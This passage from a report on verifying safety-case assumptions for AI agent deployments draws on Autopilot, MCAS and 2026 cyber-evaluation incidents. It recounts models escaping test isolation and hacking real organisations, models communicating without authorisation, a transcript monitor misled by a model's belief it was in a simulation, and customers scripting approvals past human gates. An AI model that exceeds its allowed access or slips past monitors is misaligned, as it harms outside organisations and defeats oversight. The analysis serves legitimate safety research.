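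Yet these drivers had met the requirements of Tesla's own monitoring system, which checked for hands on the wheel. NHTSA's earlier *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 43 crashes with detailed logs. In 37 of them, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. A report that covered only hand position would have shown good compliance among people who were not watching the road. Approval logs can likewise show good compliance among people who are not checking what they approve.

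The same document includes a more direct measure of use outside stated conditions. In about a quarter of 106 crashes that investigators reviewed closely, the main factor appeared to be that the driver was using Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as snow or roads with cross traffic.

These figures come only from crashes, so they don't show how often drivers in general break the conditions. If drivers were inattentive for 5% of the time they used Autopilot, and inattention made a crash 20 times as likely, inattentive drivers would account for about half of the crashes. The share would be about the same if drivers were inattentive 50% of the time and inattention had no effect on the risk of a crash. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18%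 of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change Autopilot's controls and warnings. The changes included larger alerts, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. By January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is the highest rate in any of these studies, but it measures how many cars the manufacturer changed, not whether drivers now watch the road.

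NHTSA had doubts about the remedy from the start. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In a test with the cabin camera covered, engineers could not find a difference in when the warnings began. One of the changes was optional, and a driver could turn it off while driving. The letter gives no mileage to compare the 20 crashes with, so they do not show that the remedy failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage, both with and without the remedy.

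### Four reasons for non-compliance

The developer needs to know why a customer breaks a condition, because a measure that works on a customer who refuses to comply may not help one who can't. The table separates four causes. The examples are partly inferred, since most of these studies did not ask deployers for their reasons.

| Cause | Possible example | What a contract would change | What a technical restriction would change |
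|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Employers that paid for a bias audit and kept it private | It makes refusal more costly, if the developer enforces it | It blocks the usual route, but a determined customer may script the approvals |
| Ignorance | Programmers who never read a model's licence | It informs whoever signs, who may not be the person installing the agent | It works even if nobody has read the terms, and an error message can explain the rule |
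| Ambiguity about who is covered | Some of the 23 employers that said Local Law 144 did not apply | It can define the covered customers and actions in terms that an outsider can check | It forces a decision about each action, though the developer may draw the line badly |
| Lack of means | Hospitals with nobody able to test a model for bias | Very little, unless the developer also provides staff or tools | It stops the agent when no approver is available, which gives staff a reason to look for a way round |

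Ambiguity is probably the easiest cause to remove. If a contract requires approval for "high-risk actions", each customer can decide that its own actions are not high-risk, as employers in New York could with their hiring tools. Requiring approval for "any deletion that the customer cannot reverse within 24 hours" leaves much less room for interpretation.

Jewitt and colleagues attribute the licence conflicts to convenience, limited awareness of licensing and perhaps the default settings on websites. They did not interview the programmers, but another of their results supports this explanation. In 86.4% of the conflicts between a model and an application, a compatible licence was available for the application. Inability to comply is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases, and a warning when the programmer chose a licence might have prevented many of them.

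Another customer may understand A2 and intend to keep it, but have nobody on duty at night. Threatening this customer with a penalty could lead it to write a script that approves everything, which would be worse than an honest request for an exception. An approval service run by the developer would help more, as would an agent that has read-only file access outside office hours.

The inattentive drivers don't fit neatly into the table, because many of them presumably knew the rule, were clearly covered by it and were physically able to keep it. NHTSA put much of the blame on design. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched off its steering if they persisted, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the car needed less supervision than it did. An approval screen could similarly encourage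 inattention if it presents every request as routine and makes "approve" the easiest button to press. The developer can fix such a screen without finding out which customers are careless.

### Why these rates don't carry over

The figures of 5%, 35.5% and 70.7% from these studies can't be used as the chance that a customer complies with A2, or breaks it, because each study has limits and the conditions studied are different in kind from A2.

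An employer publishes a bias audit once a year, but a customer's staff may have to approve hundreds of actions a day. A customer could keep A2 for 99.9% of its actions and still break it every week. Anyone borrowing a compliance rate would have to specify whether it counts customers, days or actions.

A frontier developer may also have more influence over its customers than any of these rule-makers had. It knows who they are, has a contract with each one, and can suspend their access if it runs the model on its own servers. This should help compliance, but customers may be using agents to save staff time, which gives them a reason to neglect approvals. None of the studies shows which effect is larger.

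A preliminary result from Jewitt and colleagues comes closest to covering these customers. Of the GitHub projects that used proprietary models through an online service, 81.5% had permissive licences. This doesn't show a breach, because a programmer can release the code that calls a model under a permissive licence and still obey the model's terms of use. The researchers leave it to future work to examine how programmers reconcile the licences with those terms.

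These studies don't rule out a compliance rate of 98%, but they give the developer little reason to assume it. Until someone has measured the real rate, a reviewer could fairly ask for the safety case to hold up at a much lower one.

### A study that would settle the matter

A useful study would start with a list of every customer that has agreed to one condition, such as human approval of irreversible actions. The researchers would define the condition clearly enough that two inspectors would normally agree on whether a customer had kept it. They would draw a random sample from the list, making sure to include small customers, customers with zero data retention and customers that run the agent at night.

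For each customer in the sample, the researchers would compare staff accounts of approvals with the logs and with approvers' responses to a dummy request. A second team would repeat some of the inspections to estimate how many breaches the first had missed. The researchers would also ask how each breach they found came about, to separate refusal from other causes.

The sample would have to be fairly large. To estimate a breach rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of customers needed is about

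1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

The invented developer has only 40 customers, so several developers would have to pool theirs. The developers might be reluctant, since the study could show that their safety cases rest on a false assumption. An independent body could collect the data and publish only the combined results.

Developers could also use the study to test remedies by randomly assigning new customers either to a contract alone or to a contract with an approval gateway. If the two groups did equally well on the dummy requests, the gateway would not be making approvers more careful, though it might still stop actions that nobody had approved. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a good model for the records to keep. NHTSA asked for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for the number of warnings, suspended drivers, and cars with the optional setting switched on.

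Customers that refuse inspection would be the hardest problem, because they may be more likely to be in breach. Suppose 300 of 400 customers agree and inspectors find 30 of them in breach. The breach rate among those inspected is 10%, but the rate among all 400 could be from 7.5%, if every customer that refused complies, to 32.5%, if none does. A developer could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring inspection in the sales contract for the agent.

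## How soon a broken condition is noticed

The risk depends on both how many customers break a condition, which a survey of breach rates would count, and how long each breach lasts. Suppose each of the invented developer's customers starts skipping approvals about once every five years. If each breach lasts three months before somebody stops it, a customer is in breach about 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25). If it lasts a day, the figure is about 0.05%. So a developer with careless customers can still keep the risk low if it notices breaches quickly.

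### Test environments with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. They hide a piece of information on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They also switch off the safeguards that would normally block this, to measure what the model itself can do. The test is acceptable only if the model can't reach anyone's real computers, so it rests on an assumption much like A1.

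In 2026 this assumption proved false in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses new models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached the internet during these tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

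The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the same day, identified all three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

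Nearly all of the three months therefore passed before anyone had a reason to look. Greg Casar, a US congressman, had asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026). He wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), gives him some support. It says that Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

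A small random sample would probably have missed the problem. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, six had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. A 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶), and a 1% sample about 6%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have needed to review about 39% of the runs and recognise the problem when it saw it.

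In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its full search in July had missed. The set included a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

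### Several disclosures, perhaps one detection

Other developers had used Irregular's tests too. In early August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model unintended internet access (Reuters, 2026). The news site The Information had reported the incident first (Fortune, 2026). On September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

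Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July, so Google knew by then at the latest, up to three months after the test. Since Anthropic had alerted Irregular on July 27, the later disclosures probably all resulted from Anthropic's search, which OpenAI's announcement had prompted. Anthropic, Meta and Google may therefore not be three independent cases for measuring detection delays. As with the 30 customers who hired the same integrator, one mistake put them all in breach and one discovery exposed them.

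The companies also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three July incidents. If Irregular is right, switching off that scenario removes the problem, but if the fault was in something several scenarios shared, every test built the same way needs checking.

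Google said that it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Its model had stopped by itself in all three instances, but the assumption that it was isolated had still failed. A safety performance indicator for isolation would have a threshold of zero outside connections, so any connection would exceed it, even if the model did nothing with the connection.

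Telling the people affected can add further delay. Anthropic took three days to do this in July. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and notification followed in September. Until they are notified, the people who run an affected system may have no reason to look for damage.

### The evaluation partner as a deployer

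Irregular is the closest documented parallel to a deployer that breaks a condition. Irregular, a separate organisation, ran the developers' models in an environment it had built, and the developers relied on a statement about that environment that they had not checked themselves.

It is less clear whether Irregular broke a rule. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration, while Anthropic described a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. Irregular sometimes deliberately gives models controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and tests without it may be unrealistic. An open connection can therefore be correct in one test and a serious failure in another. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests they lacked a clear enough record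 before.

The case also involved something close to drift. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one scenario and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. Irregular points out that people register new names all the time, so a name that passes today may fail next month, and it wants to repeat the check before each run.

Anthropic's new rules ask outside testers to write the limit on internet access as a condition of use, with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet". The old prompts stated a compliance assumption as fact, namely that the model had no internet access. This false statement made the failure harder to spot, because a model that relied on it could treat a real website as part of the simulation. An instruction would still apply if the connection turned out to be open.

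The other rules are also conditions of use. Testers should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, state which targets are in scope, and monitor the run in real time. Anthropic asks testers to commit to these practices, but a recorded check before each run would be much better evidence than a commitment.

The parallel with an ordinary deployer has limits. Customers normally use models with safeguards on, which Anthropic believes would have blocked what its models did, and few customers ask a model to attack anything. But Anthropic had the transcripts of these tests and could search them within a day once it decided to. A developer whose customer keeps the only records can't do that, so it may take longer to notice a breach.

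### What monitors missed

Irregular gives two reasons why it did not notice the problem in its logs. First, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Second, ordinary security software raises alarms about the hacking that the tests are meant to produce. The second reason is weaker for a test that should have no internet access, because any outside connection would be a clear sign of a problem. But a monitor can use that sign only if someone has specified which tests should have no access.

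Anthropic later ran the July incidents through its own monitors. One of them, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident that Anthropic considers the most worrying. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In another incident, however, the monitor caught an unreleased research model only because that model had described the harm it was causing. A developer would do well to run such a monitor on transcripts both with and without the reasoning.

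Anthropic also reports that its new monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. It built them after the incidents, so the result is weak evidence about how they would handle a failure nobody has seen yet.

The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed anything so severe. In simulated tests that recreated the broken conditions, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates do not predict how often the models would behave this way in real use, because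 the tests used an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

This gives the invented developer a reason to reopen other parts of the safety case as well as the assumption that failed. If the agent reached an unapproved site, A1 would be false, and the obvious response would be to repair the gateway. The agent's actions there would also be evidence about G2, the claim that it behaves acceptably under the stated conditions.

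### Signs that people saw and did not act on

A developer may see evidence of a problem and still not act on it for weeks. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the Hugging Face breach that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated it. The breach followed in July. Anthropic describes a milder example from its training, in which automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

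In other cases, a broken condition goes unnoticed because nobody is checking the right place. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic later found that those platforms had lacked safeguards against help with biological weapons, and raised the February rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but concluded that other, still unknown problems of this kind had become more likely. Correcting the rating was right, and a dynamic safety case would require it. But no trigger attached to a recorded assumption could have prompted the correction, because nobody had recorded the assumption that every platform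 had its filters on.

### Pilots who were expected to respond

A false assumption can also remain in place after an obvious accident. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and promptly correct it using existing procedures. Boeing controlled the software but not the airlines and crews on whom that response depended.

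On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and all 189 people on board died. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to put the relevant procedure into their flight manuals. The order restated the condition to pilots but did not change the assumption about how they would respond. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people, although its crew had carried out part of the procedure. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

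The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, examined the assumption in a September 2019 report. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by triggering only MCAS. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, so the crews had to divide their attention among alarms while working out what was wrong, a harder task than the test pilots had faced.

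The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that pilots might face at once, and to make any changes to design, procedures or training that the reassessment showed were needed. It wanted manufacturers of other airliners to check their own assumptions in the same way. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond, and then to write those methods into its rules for certifying aircraft.

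The same advice applies to A2. Testing whether approvers read a single request carefully on a quiet morning would be like triggering MCAS alone. A better test would give them a deadline, an agent with a persuasive explanation, and 50 requests, with one they ought to refuse hidden among them.

### Which triggers would have fired

The table applies the kinds of trigger proposed earlier for the invented agent to these cases.

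| Case | Trigger that would have fired | Trigger that would not have fired |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta and Google tests | Any outside connection, if someone had recorded that the test should have none | Missing logs, since Anthropic had its transcripts throughout |
| OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach | Unauthorised messages between agents, which a team saw in late May | A report of harm, until the breach in July |
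| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | A report of an incident, but only from August | The same trigger in June or July |
| Missing filters on contractor platforms | A regular review, if it had listed every place where the models run | Any trigger tied to an assumption in the February report |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The first accident | A check that pilots had a written procedure, since one already existed |

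A new model version is the easiest trigger to detect, and it occurred several times in the isolation failures because developers were running the tests to assess new models. But the required response to a new version is to repeat the tests, and the assumption had failed in the tests themselves, so each new model was another chance for the same accident. A developer relying on this trigger needs to check the test environment as well as the model.

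A six-month review of an assumption last confirmed in January would have been due in July. It would have helped only if the reviewer had tried to connect to the internet from inside the test. If the reviewer had just asked the two companies whether the environment was isolated, both would have said yes.

The invented developer finally noticed the broken condition through news of a similar failure at another company. The EU's Code of Practice includes a trigger of this kind, and the developer should add one to its list. This would take very little effort, but the trigger depends on somebody finding a failure first and on other companies publishing theirs.

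### Where a developer cannot look

Anthropic could search its test transcripts because it had kept them. The terms of sale and where the model runs determine what a developer can see of a customer's use.

| Arrangement | What the developer can examine | Could it notice a script approving deletions? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps records for a limited time | Recent activity, including patterns across sessions | Yes, if approvals appear in the records and someone looks in time |
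| Customer stores the records and the developer runs automated checks | What the checks are designed to find | Possibly, but the customer receives the alert |
| Zero data retention | Each request while the model is handling it | Only with a check that works on one request at a time |
| Model runs on the customer's closed or classified network | Whatever the customer is willing and allowed to pass on | Only through the customer, or an inspector with clearance |
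| Customer downloads the weights | Nothing, unless someone reports it | No |

Anthropic's terms have recently moved between the first three rows. It introduced 30-day retention with its model Claude Fable 5, arguing that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction alone would miss it. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of activity for serious misuse and send alerts straight to the customer, without needing review by Anthropic staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and gave eligible customers zero retention on its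 newest Fable models until it was ready. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

These terms help with some conditions much more than others. The automated systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Anthropic does not list skipped approvals among the things they look for. The approval step may also run entirely in the customer's software, outside the developer's monitoring. If the customer is breaking the condition, an alert sent only to the customer goes to the party with the least reason to report it.

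Thirty days is also short compared with the delays in these cases. If a customer's agent did something in April and nobody asked about it until late July, a developer with 30-day retention would have no records from April left to search. A continuing breach would still show up in the latest month's records, but the developer couldn't tell when it began or what had happened before that month. Customers who hold their own records could keep them longer. A safety case that relies on searching old logs should therefore state how long the logs are kept and who may open them.

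A developer that can't monitor how its model is used on a closed network or from downloaded weights has to rely on the customer's own checks or on restrictions that work without monitoring, and these bring further assumptions.

### A record of detection delays

A public list of incidents can't show how quickly developers notice breaches, because it leaves out breaches nobody has found. Suppose two breaches begin at the start of each month for a year, and somebody finds one of each pair after a month and the other after 13 months. At the end of the year, the list contains 12 breaches, all found within a month, so the average delay appears to be one month when it is actually seven. The January incident shows the same effect on a small scale, since until August the longest delay Anthropic knew of was about three months.

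A useful record would have at least these dates for every broken condition, whether or not it caused harm:

- when the condition stopped being true
- when anyone first saw a sign of it
- when someone recognised what the sign meant
- when the people affected were told
- when somebody revised the safety case.

It should also say who discovered the broken condition and what prompted the discovery, and count the deployments under observation, including those where the developer can't see the logs. Recording when the first sign appeared and when someone recognized it would show whether a developer needs better monitors or needs people to respond to the ones it has.

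Developers can plant breaches to account for those that would otherwise go undiscovered. With a customer's agreement, a developer could let a script approve harmless deletions of dummy files, tell as few people as possible, and time how long its monitoring takes to notice. Because the developer knows when each planted breach began, it could also count the ones its monitoring missed. If it planted 29 and found every one within a week, it could be 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of such breaches in that time, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This works only if the planted breaches resemble real ones and the monitoring staff don't know when to expect them.

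The developer should run the exercise separately for customers that send logs and customers with zero retention. If it finds breaches within a day in the first group but misses most of them in the second, it could rely on monitoring for A2 only in the first group.
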